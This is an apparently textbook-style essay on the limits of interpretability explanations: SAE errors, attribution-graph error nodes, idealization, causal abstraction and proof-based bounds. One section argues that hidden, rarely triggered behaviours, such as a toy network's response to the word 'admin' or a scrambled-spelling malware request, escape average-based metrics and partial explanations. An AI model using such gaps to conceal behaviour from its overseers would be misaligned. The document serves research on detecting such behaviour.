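Suppose someone retrains the toy network to leave a string open whenever it contains the word `admin`, as 1 per cent of strings do. Another 4 per cent are double-quoted strings with three apostrophes, which the network still closes with the wrong mark. Explanation A covers the apostrophe error but not the `admin` behaviour, and explanation B does the reverse.

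| Explanation | Matches on all strings | On strings with `admin` | On double-quoted strings with three apostrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| B | 96% | 100% | 0% |

A has the better average score, although it misses the new behaviour entirely. The omission is even harder to see in the loss. If one token in fifty is a closing mark, the strings with `admin` affect one token in 5,000, and an error of 5 nats on each of those tokens raises the average loss by only 0.001 nats. For a network with a loss of 2 and a baseline of 13, A would recover 99.99 per cent of the loss. On the illustrative scaling curve, its compute-equivalent score would be 98 per cent.

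Scoring the strings with `admin` separately reveals the problem, but researchers would do this only if they already suspected that the word mattered. The test set may also contain no such strings. If the word occurred in one string in 10,000, a random test set of 1,000 strings would have a 90 per cent chance of not including it.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Test data can also miss a behaviour because they resemble the training data too closely. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether networks simplified using familiar data still matched the originals on new data.

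They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. The networks had to predict closing brackets, as in `([]{})`, and the researchers scored only brackets that closed at least 10 positions after they opened. The first layer learned to work out the nesting depth at each position, and the second used the depth to find the most recent bracket that was still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

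- *Singular value decomposition* (SVD) finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They kept only the first few directions of the attention head's queries and keys.
- *Clustering* sorts similar queries or keys into groups. They replaced each query and key with the centre of the nearest group.
- *One-hot attention* makes the head attend only to the position with the highest score.

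With just four SVD dimensions, the simplified networks made the same prediction as the originals on nearly 100 per cent of familiar bracket patterns, but they disagreed much more often on new patterns, which the originals handled almost perfectly. Clustering also produced a gap. On more deeply nested sequences, the originals were about 75 per cent accurate, and a version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded. One-hot attention matched the originals on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting. A researcher would therefore have underestimated the network by relying on SVD and overestimated it by relying on one-hot attention.

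Friedman and colleagues think that the simplified queries and keys captured coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer differences that the networks needed on new data. SVD and clustering preserve the features that vary most, which aren't always the ones that most affect the answer. An SVD that keeps 99 per cent of the variance can discard a feature that accounts for the other 1 per cent, even though that feature may determine the answer on an unfamiliar input.

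The researchers also tested SVD on four-layer networks they had trained to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the simplified network agreed with the original on characters the original had predicted correctly. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially for repeated words. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent in Java and as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. But they found no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, possibly because other clues in human-written code help to predict the brackets.

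Fitting the simplifications to more varied data might narrow some of these gaps. The networks were small. Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplifying a whole circuit at once could cause larger changes, but they did not test this.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

An SAE's *error* on an input is the difference between the real activations and the SAE's reconstruction of them. In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested how much these errors matter in GPT-2 small. He replaced activations in the residual stream either with the SAE's reconstruction or with a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, measured by KL divergence. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee took the reconstruction's larger effect as a sign that SAE errors are systematic rather than random.

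Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the measurement but questioned the comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a random change is mostly unlike what the model normally encounters. Suppose activations have 100 dimensions, with a variance of 100 in the first and 1 in each of the others. The first dimension then accounts for an average of 1 per cent of a random change's squared length, but about half of the total squared length of the differences between pairs of real activations.

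Lee and Heimersheim compared the SAE errors with differences between two activations, scaled to the same length. They used pairs of real activations and pairs of artificial ones with the same averages and correlations. Changing activations by these differences affected predictions about as much as the SAE errors did at layer 6, but the match varied considerably between layers. SAE errors in GPT-2 therefore do affect predictions, but in at least some layers they are not unusually harmful for their size.

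The size of an error also doesn't reliably predict its effect. Lee and Heimersheim note that SAEs trained to preserve the model's output generally have large reconstruction errors but change predictions little. By contrast, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal research log, reports that in the middle layers it studied, SAEs explained a higher share of the variance at larger scales but preserved the model's behaviour less well. The log attributes this to the growing variance of the activations. If the variance rises from 100 to 400 and the squared error from 20 to 40, the share explained rises from 80 to 90 per cent even though the error has doubled.

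Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) write in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that Gurnee's effect disappears with the newer comparison, a slightly stronger claim than Lee and Heimersheim's layer-by-layer results support. They also investigated what the errors contain by fitting a linear map that predicts an SAE's error from the original activations, using SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. If an SAE hasn't learned a feature, the map can often predict the resulting error from that feature's direction in the activations. They call the part the map predicts *linear error* and the rest *nonlinear error*. The map predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE.

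In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, provided L0 stayed the same. For example, a small SAE might leave 20 per cent of the variance unexplained, with 10 points from linear error and 10 from nonlinear error. A larger one might leave 14 per cent, with 4 points from linear error and still 10 from nonlinear error. If this pattern continued, no SAE with that L0 could leave less than 10 per cent unexplained, however large its dictionary.

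Engels and colleagues think the nonlinear error contains fewer features that a larger SAE could learn. To test this, they trained new SAEs on each type of error. The SAE for nonlinear error did modestly worse. It left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for linear error, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. A better way of choosing the active features reduced the total error by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

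Both types of error increased the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error isn't just noise with no effect on the model's output. The errors also varied across tokens, and larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. But the claim that nonlinear error stays constant as SAEs grow is extrapolated from existing SAEs, and in other layers this error fell somewhat with dictionary size. Predicting an error with a linear map also doesn't explain it. Adding the map to an SAE would improve the reconstruction, but it would also add a large matrix with no readable features.

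Part of what an SAE misses may be how features combine. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations made from SAE features. Real activations are surrounded by a plateau where small changes hardly affect the output. Artificial activations lacked these plateaus even when their statistics were realistic, so a list of active features probably doesn't capture everything that affects the model's computation.

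### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Anthropic's *attribution graphs*, diagrams of how a model produces its output on one prompt, explicitly include the part of the computation that is unexplained. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built these graphs with cross-layer transcoders, which approximate a model's multi-layer perceptrons using features that can each write to several later layers. When the transcoders replaced the perceptrons in an 18-layer research model, its top choice of next token matched the original model's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.

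To study one prompt, the researchers keep the attention patterns from the original run and add back whatever the features missed as fixed quantities. The outputs match the original model's exactly only because of this correction. The graph shows the missing quantities as *error nodes*, alongside nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. An error node influences later nodes but has no inputs, so a researcher who traces a path back to one cannot trace it any further.

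Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. They first convert the inputs to each node into shares that add up to 1, ignoring whether each input is positive or negative.

- The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that a researcher can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens, rather than to an error node.
- The *completeness score* is the average share of a node's inputs that come from tokens or features, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

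Here is a small invented graph in which a token activates feature B, B activates feature A, and A determines the output.

| Node | Share of input from the previous step | Share from error nodes | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| Feature A | 80% | 20% | 0.9 |
| Feature B | 70% | 30% | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |

The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.50. The completeness score is (1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.72 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.9 + 0.72), or 0.81. Errors compound in the replacement score, so it falls faster than the completeness score when chains are long.

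One real example is the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", followed by "telephone". The graph from the cross-layer transcoder has completeness and replacement scores of 0.80 and 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, which produces longer chains, the scores are 0.78 and 0.37.

Even these graphs are too large to read, so the researchers prune the less influential nodes and count them as errors. For a prompt in which the model completes an invented acronym, the number of nodes and the completeness score change together:

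| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph can also have gaps that neither score counts. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out how an induction head located it. The paths from "Sally" to the output still count as explained.

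The scores also don't measure whether the features interact as the model's own components do. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to the model and its replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers at EleutherAI, Goodfire AI, Google DeepMind and other organisations have since worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend the work, and published their results on Neuronpedia, an interpretability research website. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed incompleteness among the field's open problems.

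### Claims that tolerate gaps and claims that don't

A partial explanation can often support a positive claim, such as "this circuit chooses the closing mark". If researchers change the type neuron from +1 to −1 and the network switches from a double mark to a single one, they have good evidence for the claim on those inputs, whatever the rest of the network does. Ameisen and colleagues identified mechanisms in this way even in graphs with many error nodes.

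A negative claim, such as "nothing in this network helps to write malicious code", is much harder to support, because one exception refutes it and that exception could be in any part that the explanation leaves out. Suppose activations have a total variance of 1,000 and an SAE leaves 10 per cent of it, or 100, unexplained. A feature for malicious code that is active at strength 5 on one token in 10,000 contributes about 25/10,000, or 0.0025, to the variance, which is 40,000 times smaller than the unexplained part.

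Ameisen and colleagues describe a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal. They think the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. Attempts to misuse a model are often unusual in this way, so an explanation may be least complete on the inputs that matter most for safety.

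A feature missing from an attribution graph may still be relevant. By default, these graphs show only active features, but a feature can matter because something has switched it off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found "can't answer" features that are suppressed when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model makes up an answer, they need to know what suppressed those features, but the graph doesn't include them.

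Some claims that sound positive depend on a negative one. "Removing this circuit will stop the behaviour" is true only if nothing else, such as a backup head, can produce the behaviour. By contrast, someone who finds one component that reliably helps to write malicious code has reason for concern, even if the rest of the network is unexplained. Finding no such component in a partial explanation is much weaker evidence that the network is safe. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

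Ordinary testing can support the claim that a behaviour is rare, without any explanation of the network. If a behaviour never occurs on 3 million random inputs, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that it occurs on fewer than about one in a million inputs from the same source. This estimate doesn't cover inputs from other sources, or inputs that someone has designed to trigger the behaviour. To support a stronger claim, an explanation would have to cover every part of the network that could produce the behaviour, or come with a limit on how much the unexplained parts could change the output.

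## Idealization and how much falsehood an explanation may contain

Besides leaving things out, an explanation can include statements its author knows are false. Scientists do this routinely. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T, where R is a constant. Its derivation assumes that molecules take up no space and don't attract each other, which isn't true of any real gas. The van der Waals equation corrects for both. Here are the pressures the two equations give for one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin.

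| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 litres | 1.001 atmospheres | 0.997 atmospheres | 0.4% |
| 0.5 litres | 49.2 atmospheres | 39.5 atmospheres | 25% |

The ideal gas law's false assumptions hardly matter at low pressure, and the law explains well why a balloon expands as it rises. Similarly, ignoring friction works well when there is little of it. A block on a frictionless 30-degree slope accelerates at 4.9 metres per second squared. With a friction coefficient of 0.05 it accelerates at 4.5, so the frictionless account is nearly right. But with a coefficient of 0.7, a block at rest doesn't move.

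Some convenient falsehoods are harmful. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) contrasts the gas law with a 2021 model of nitrogen pollution from the Dutch health institute, RIVM. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The modellers later removed this assumption because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms.

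### Omission, approximation and idealization

London's Tube map leaves out the streets, which is *abstraction*. It also draws winding tunnels as straight lines, which Sullivan uses as an example of idealization because the map shows something false.

In the network that closes quotation marks, the statement "the detector responds to opening marks" omits apostrophes, while "the detector's activation is 0 at every other character" is false, because the activation is 0.4 at an apostrophe. But anyone who uses the first statement to predict the network's answers needs some value for the detector at an apostrophe, and will probably use 0. An omission can therefore have the same effect as a falsehood when people use an explanation to make predictions.

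In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2011) defines an *approximation* as an inexact description of a system, and an *idealization* as a second system whose properties inexactly describe the first. The statement "the head's total is about 1 for double-quoted strings" is an approximation in this sense, and a copy of the network with the 0.4 changed to 0 is an idealization.

The distinction matters because the second system may not exist. As a sphere grows, the ratio of its surface to its volume, 3/r, approaches zero, but there is no infinitely large sphere with a ratio of zero. Norton argues that familiar infinite systems in statistical physics can have unexpected or even inconsistent properties, and should count only as approximations. Ablated neural networks don't have this problem, because researchers can build and run them.

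Most of the literature uses "idealization" more loosely. Michael Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), takes it to mean any distortion that scientists deliberately introduce into a theory. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, argue that the word covers three practices with different justifications:

- *Galilean idealization* makes a problem easier to calculate, as the frictionless plane does. Treating layer normalization, a rescaling step in transformers, as linear is an example from interpretability.
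- *Minimalist idealization* keeps only the factors that make a difference to the result. Philosophers often cite the gas law as an example.
- *Multiple-models idealization* uses several models with incompatible assumptions, each of which captures part of the phenomenon. Chemists use two such models of how atoms bond.

The philosopher Ernan McMullin defended Galilean idealizations by arguing that scientists can in principle replace them as science progresses. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes a related view, that idealizations are harmless if correcting them would hardly change a model's predictions. Wayne, in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, objects that this view is too restrictive and that idealizations that aren't harmless in this sense can also explain. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue for a looser check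 that doesn't require scientists to reverse an idealization completely.

Interpretability researchers can often carry out even the strict check. They can put the 0.4 back, run both versions on the same strings and count the differences. The check is harder when they don't know what the correction should look like. For instance, they can add an SAE's error back to its reconstruction as a list of numbers, but the result is no longer an explanation anyone can read.

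### Why a falsehood might help

Michael Strevens holds that idealizations indicate which factors make no difference to the result. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) illustrates this with the assumption that molecules don't interact, which is so obviously false that a competent reader takes it as a sign that the interactions don't matter.

But a true equation can convey the same information. The virial equation multiplies the ideal pressure by a series of correction terms, 1 + B/V + C/V² + …. For carbon dioxide at 24.6 litres per mole, the first correction is about −0.005, so a reader can see that the interactions hardly matter without having to assume they don't exist. Sullivan accepts this but still thinks the idealization is useful because it separates what is relevant from what isn't. Flagging also depends on the reader. Someone who doesn't know how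 the detector treats apostrophes won't recognise the 0 as false and may take it as a measurement.

Catherine Elgin argues that a falsehood can exemplify a feature it shares with the real thing. A paint card exemplifies a colour because it has that colour and draws attention to it, even though the card differs from a painted wall in other ways. Similarly, the pressure of an ideal gas rises with temperature nearly as it does in a real gas, and the ideal gas makes the relationship easier to see.

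Critics reply that the shared feature is a truth about real gases, that all of the understanding comes from this truth, and that the falsehood only makes it easier to reach. Even if they are right, the falsehood may be worth keeping for that reason. But researchers who simplify a network should then say which feature the simplified version shares with the original, so that others can test whether both have it.

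Angela Potochnik holds that idealizations reveal causal patterns to people who can't follow every cause at once. Her example, as Fleisher presents it, is a model of vampire bats that share food with hungry neighbours. Suppose a bat gains 3 when it receives a meal and loses 1 when it gives one, and two bats can feed each other in each of ten rounds. If both share, each gains 20. A bat that never gives receives only one meal from a sharer that retaliates, so it gains 3.

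The model of repeated sharing among bats assumes that they reproduce asexually and that their population is infinite, so the more successful strategy always spreads. Unlike the forces between molecules at low pressure, the factors these assumptions leave out make a difference. Potochnik thinks the model must leave them out to show the effect of repeated sharing. But a user can't tell from the model when those factors outweigh this effect. In a colony of ten bats, for instance, the only two sharers might die in an accident, and sharing would disappear however much it benefited the bats.

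### How much detail a mechanism needs

Philosophers who study mechanisms also disagree about whether more detail improves an explanation. Carl Craver and David Kaplan argue in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that only relevant details do, and that relevance depends on the contrast someone wants to explain. Suppose someone asks why the network closed a string with a single quotation mark rather than a double one. The 0.4 is relevant if the string began with a double mark and contained three apostrophes, but irrelevant if it began with a single mark and contained none. Craver and Kaplan hold that, other things being equal, a model with more of the relevant details explains more.

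In *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013), Arnon Levy and William Bechtel emphasise what scientists gain by leaving details out. One of their examples is a pattern that recurs in gene networks, in which gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z switches on only when both are active. If Y takes ten minutes to build up, a two-minute burst of X has no effect on Z, while a thirty-minute burst switches it on. This is true whatever the molecular details of the genes, so an explanation that includes only the connections applies to many different cells.

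These positions are closer than they appear, because Craver and Kaplan could agree that the chemistry is irrelevant to why short bursts fail. Details that make a very small difference are harder to judge, and neural networks have many of them. Changing one weight might lower the probability of a double mark from 0.9820 to 0.9819. Nearly all of the network's million weights are relevant to explaining the exact probability, and the complete explanation is the list of weights, but most of them are irrelevant to explaining which mark the network chooses. Researchers therefore have to state how precise a prediction they want before they can decide which details to include.

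Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest a minimum level of detail for explanations. They borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between a system's goal, the algorithm it uses and the physical implementation of that algorithm. Mechanism faithfulness concerns the algorithm, so an explanation can leave out how computer chips multiply matrices. But its steps must match stages of the network's computation, and it must be precise enough to run as a program.

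### Fleisher's defence of simplified explanations

Philosophers first applied these ideas to methods that explain an AI system's decisions in terms of its inputs. One such method, LIME, makes small changes to an input, records how the system's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results.

Suppose a bank's system scores applicants by multiplying their income, in tens of thousands of pounds, by their years in their current job. For an applicant with an income of 3 and one year in the job, the score is 3. Near this applicant, a linear explanation would be roughly

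score ≈ 3 + 1 × (income − 3) + 3 × (years − 1)

The formula gives 3.40 for an income of 3.1 and 1.1 years, close to the true score of 3.41. For an income of 6 and 3 years, it gives 12, but the true score is 18. The explanation is accurate for values near the applicant's, even though the bank's system multiplies and the explanation only adds.

Critics call such explanations rationalizations. Fleisher restates their argument as follows:

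- The explanation computes a different function from the original system.
- It sometimes predicts different outputs.
- An explanation with both defects probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
- Therefore, these explanations don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because successful scientific models have the same defects. LIME also has the benefits of idealization. Its linear models are simple enough to work out by hand. To explain how a system classified a picture, it greys out the regions that made no important difference. It also focuses on small changes, which are the ones a loan applicant can most easily make.

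These benefits suggest, but don't prove, that an explanation is a useful idealization. Fleisher points out that anyone can invent a simple, obviously false model, so the explanation must also predict well. He concedes that LIME and SHAP, another popular method, often disagree about which inputs mattered most for the same decision, and that some of these methods fail under deliberate attacks.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that a false explanation can't give understanding, but it is less help to someone who claims to have found a network's mechanism. The applicant can learn from the linear formula that another year in the job would help. The formula is still wrong as an account of the system's steps, because the system never adds anything. A circuit can simplify a network's steps, as the version without apostrophes does, but an explanation that replaces them with other steps needs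 a different justification.

### Sullivan's criteria applied to mean ablation

Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows what these methods aim for but not whether they achieve it. *SIDEs* proposes checking an idealization in four stages. These stages might apply to mean ablation, which treats a varying activity as constant.

| Stage | What Sullivan requires | For mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The explanation suits its use | Finding which parts choose the closing mark, for example, but not certifying the network |
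| Practice | The kind of idealization is justified for that purpose | Minimalist, so researchers distort only what makes no difference |
| Ideals and rules | The explanation passes a test of what the practice aims for | The network's answers stay the same after the ablation |
| Presentation | Users understand the explanation's purpose and limits | Readers know which activities are averages, and over what data |

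An explanation can fail at the first stage even if it describes the system correctly. Some methods tell rejected loan applicants what they could change to be accepted. If an applicant's race made the most difference to the decision, such a method will leave race out, because the applicant can't change it. Sullivan thinks this omission can be legitimate in practical advice, but it misleads an applicant who wants to know why the bank rejected them.

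For the third stage, Sullivan considers three possible rules:

- *Map*: the explanation and the original system give the same output on every input.
- *Elimination*: for a given decision, removing any set of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the decision unchanged.
- *Prob*: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP fail the map rule. In one comparison of such methods, the best agreed with the original system only about 85 per cent of the time. Sullivan also knew of no experiment that tests elimination. Ablation can serve as that experiment for the internal parts of a network, provided researchers decide what "removing" a part means.

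Suppose we remove a neuron by fixing its activation at its average. If a neuron counts the characters in a string but doesn't affect the closing mark, replacing its varying count with an average of 20 changes none of the network's answers. This idealization passes both the map and elimination tests.

The neuron for the type of quotation mark gives a less sensible result. In the earlier comparison of ablations, 80 of 100 strings used double marks and this neuron's average was 0.6. Fixing the neuron at that value makes the network close every string with a double mark, which matches the original network on 80 strings. This passes the prob version of map with a threshold of 75 per cent, even though the ablation has removed the mechanism that the explanation is about. Sullivan warns that even a probability of 0.8 may be too low to show that an explanation identifies what makes the difference.

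Elimination applies to one decision at a time, so its result shouldn't depend on what other strings are in the dataset, but here it does. On any double-quoted string, fixing the type neuron at its average of 0.6 leaves the answer unchanged, so the neuron counts as irrelevant. If only 20 of the 100 strings used double marks, the average would be −0.6, and the same neuron would count as relevant to the same string. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing several stand-in values, including ones from strings of the opposite type.

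Mean ablation also hides contributions that hardly vary, such as the mechanism that makes a model output a name at all in the John-and-Mary task. It supports the claim that variation in such a part doesn't matter, but the part itself does matter, and a diagram that leaves it out can mislead readers about this.

Elimination applies to every set of supposedly irrelevant parts, and there are far too many sets to test, as with Wang and colleagues' completeness check. Ablating all the parts together tests only one set, and parts with opposite effects can cancel out in that test.

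When an explanation fails as a minimalist idealization, Sullivan suggests using several methods together as a multiple-models idealization. With ablation, for example, researchers might call a part of the network irrelevant only if the answers stay the same whether its output is replaced with zero, mean or resampled values. But they would need a rule for cases where the methods disagree, and Sullivan notes that several explanations can confuse users.

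### Approximate causal abstraction

Sullivan's rules for agreement are either strict or depend on a threshold. A branch of mathematics called *causal abstraction* can measure the size of an error as well as how often it occurs. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) traces the theory's foundations to a 2017 paper by Rubenstein and colleagues on when two causal models are equivalent. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) extended the theory to simplified models that are only roughly right.

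They compare a detailed model L with a simpler model H. A function τ translates each state of L into a state of H, and a function ω translates each intervention, a change that someone makes to the system, in the same way. There are then two ways to predict the result of an intervention i on an input u. One is to carry it out in L and translate the result. The other is to translate the intervention first and carry it out in H. The error of H is the largest distance between the two results:

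error = max over u and i of distance( τ(L(u, i)), H(u, ω(i)) )

The full definition also translates the inputs, using whichever translation gives the smallest error. H is an approximate abstraction of L with tolerance α if the error is at most α. If α is zero, the abstraction is exact.

For the network that closes quotation marks, let H have only two variables, the type of the opening mark and the attention head's total. According to H, the total is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one. The allowed interventions set the type neuron at the opening mark to +1 or −1. In the real network, each apostrophe lowers the total by 0.4. Suppose 90 of 100 strings contain no apostrophes, 6 double-quoted strings contain one each, and 4 contain three each. The errors in the total for these three groups are then 0, 0.4 and 1.2, respectively.

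| Measure | Distance in the total | Wrong closing mark counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1.2 | 1 |
| Average over strings | 0.072 | 0.04 |
| Share of strings with an error of at least 1 | 4% | 4% |

The average error is an average over inputs rather than a maximum, but it still uses the intervention that gives the highest result. It can be tiny even if the explanation is completely wrong about something rare, such as the strings with `admin`. The share of large errors has the same weakness, but many small errors don't increase it.

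Limiting the worst-case error rules out such exceptions, but it can also reject a useful explanation because of one strange input. Beckers and colleagues observe that people often use abstractions to ignore rare cases. Someone could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan is very unlikely to do this. They therefore also define an error measure that gives more weight to the more likely ways of carrying out an intervention. Researchers can apply the same idea to networks by giving less weight to activations that never occur in normal use.

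The error also depends on the distance measure, which Beckers and colleagues deliberately let the user choose. For a string with one apostrophe, the error is 0.4 when measured on the total but zero when measured on the closing mark, so it matters only to someone who wants to know how close the network is to making a mistake.

A small error in a detailed description can also become a large one after simplification. Suppose the real total is 0.004, and an explanation of the activations gives −0.006. The error is 0.01, but if H records only whether the total is positive, its error is 1. Beckers and colleagues prove that if the detailed description has an error of at most α, the error after simplification is at most kα, where k is the largest factor by which the translation magnifies a difference. In this example, k is at least 100, so a tolerance for errors in activations doesn't guarantee a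 similar tolerance for errors in behaviour.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues have applied causal abstraction to neural networks since 2021. In their *interchange interventions*, researchers run a network on one input, copy some of its activations into a run on another, and check whether the answer changes as the simpler model predicts. For example, copying the type neuron's activation from a run on a single-quoted string into a run on a double-quoted one should make the network close the second string with a single quote. The usual score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

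Suppose researchers copy activations into the 100 strings in the example, and 80 per cent of the copied activations come from double-quoted strings. H is wrong only when the receiving string has three apostrophes and the copied type is double, which is 3.2 per cent of swaps. The score is 96.8 per cent, slightly higher than the 96 per cent without swaps, because copying in a single-quote mark hides the effect of the apostrophes. This score is an average over inputs and interventions. Researchers can search for swaps that cause larger errors, but on a large language model they can test only a tiny fraction of possible swaps, so they may miss the largest error.

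## Proof length and surprise accounting

A mathematical proof can cover every case, unlike tests on a sample of interventions. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy on its task. It scores the result on the length of the proof and on how close the bound is to the true accuracy.

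Of the 100 strings in the quotation-mark example, 90 contain no apostrophes and 6 contain one. Someone who knows that the detector's response to an apostrophe is at most 0.5 can prove that the head's total stays positive for those 6 strings, and therefore that the network closes at least 96 strings correctly. Someone who knows only that the response is at most 1 can't rule out a total of 0 for the 6 strings, and can prove only that the network closes at least 90 correctly.

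Each proof combines a computation, which takes the network's weights and returns a number, with a general argument that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the true accuracy. The argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by counting the floating-point operations (FLOPs) in the computation, each a single addition or multiplication. They define its *tightness* as the proven accuracy divided by the true accuracy. The shortest possible proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 0 per cent, which is true of every network.

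### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to find the largest of K whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task called *max-of-K*. In the main experiments K was 4. Each transformer had one attention head, no multi-layer perceptron and 8,320 weights. On average, the transformers answered 99.92 per cent of inputs correctly.

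All 151 work in much the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one smaller, then copies the numbers it attends to into the output. On the input 5, 9, 8, 2, the 9 gets about 77 per cent of the attention, the 8 gets 22 per cent and the others share less than 1 per cent, so 9 receives the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head.

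The *brute-force proof* uses none of this. It runs the network on all 64^4, or 16.8 million, inputs and counts the correct answers.

The *cubic proof* uses the fact that an attention head computes a weighted average. For example, the network must be right on the input 12, 7, 40, 31 if it is right on every simpler input that keeps the 40 and the final 31 but mixes in only one other number from the list, such as 12, 12, 40, 31 or 7, 7, 40, 31. It is therefore enough to check combinations of three numbers, assuming the worst possible order for each. The proof is called cubic because the number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

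The *subcubic proofs* do not check every combination of three numbers. For numbers well below the largest, they assume the network receives whichever one would push its output furthest towards a wrong answer. Some also replace the table of attention scores with its main component, which represents the size of each number and is about 620 times as large as the next component. Gross and colleagues combined such shortcuts in 100 ways, for 102 proof strategies in all.

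| Proof | FLOPs | Average proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.07 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Subcubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Subcubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Subcubic, with the cheapest method for attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The FLOPs and dimensions are rounded to powers of two. Gross and colleagues plotted proof length against bound tightness and found a clear trade-off, with tighter bounds requiring longer proofs.

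The *mean+diff trick* uses a fact about the network to tighten a bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms. The terms are either 10 and 0 or 0 and 10, depending on a quantity y, and the second also varies by up to 0.1 with another quantity, z. The sum is always at least 9.9. But minimizing each term separately gives 0 and −0.1, which proves only that the sum is at least −0.1. Moving the second term's average for each y into the first term before minimizing gives 10 and −0.1, which proves the bound of 9.9. The trick requires knowing that the second term depends mostly on y.

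### Unexplained dimensionality

The last column of the table gives each proof's *unexplained dimensionality*, which is the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour in full if the structure that the proof assumes is correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or 1.07 billion numbers. The cubic proof needs only five tables of scores, with 12,800 entries in total.

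Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive and conclude that short proofs both require and provide understanding. The evidence is limited, because 100 of the 102 strategies are variations on the same few ideas. Even the proofs in the table with the fewest unexplained dimensions still have about 4,000 of them, in a network with 8,320 weights. The copying matrix alone has 4,096 entries, and the researchers found no way to bound its behaviour with little computation.

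They also checked whether a more faithful interpretation gives a tighter bound for proofs of the same length. Some proofs treat the attention scores as depending only on the size of each number. This approximation is more accurate in some of the 151 networks than in others, and the bounds were tighter where it was more accurate. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the approximation's accuracy accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in tightness.

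### Why the bounds loosen

Ordinary ablation replaces the values of a network's unexplained parts with zeros, averages or samples. A proof in effect uses the values that do the most damage, which Gross and colleagues call *pessimal ablation*. This removes the arbitrary choice of replacement values, but small errors can then add up and make the bound useless.

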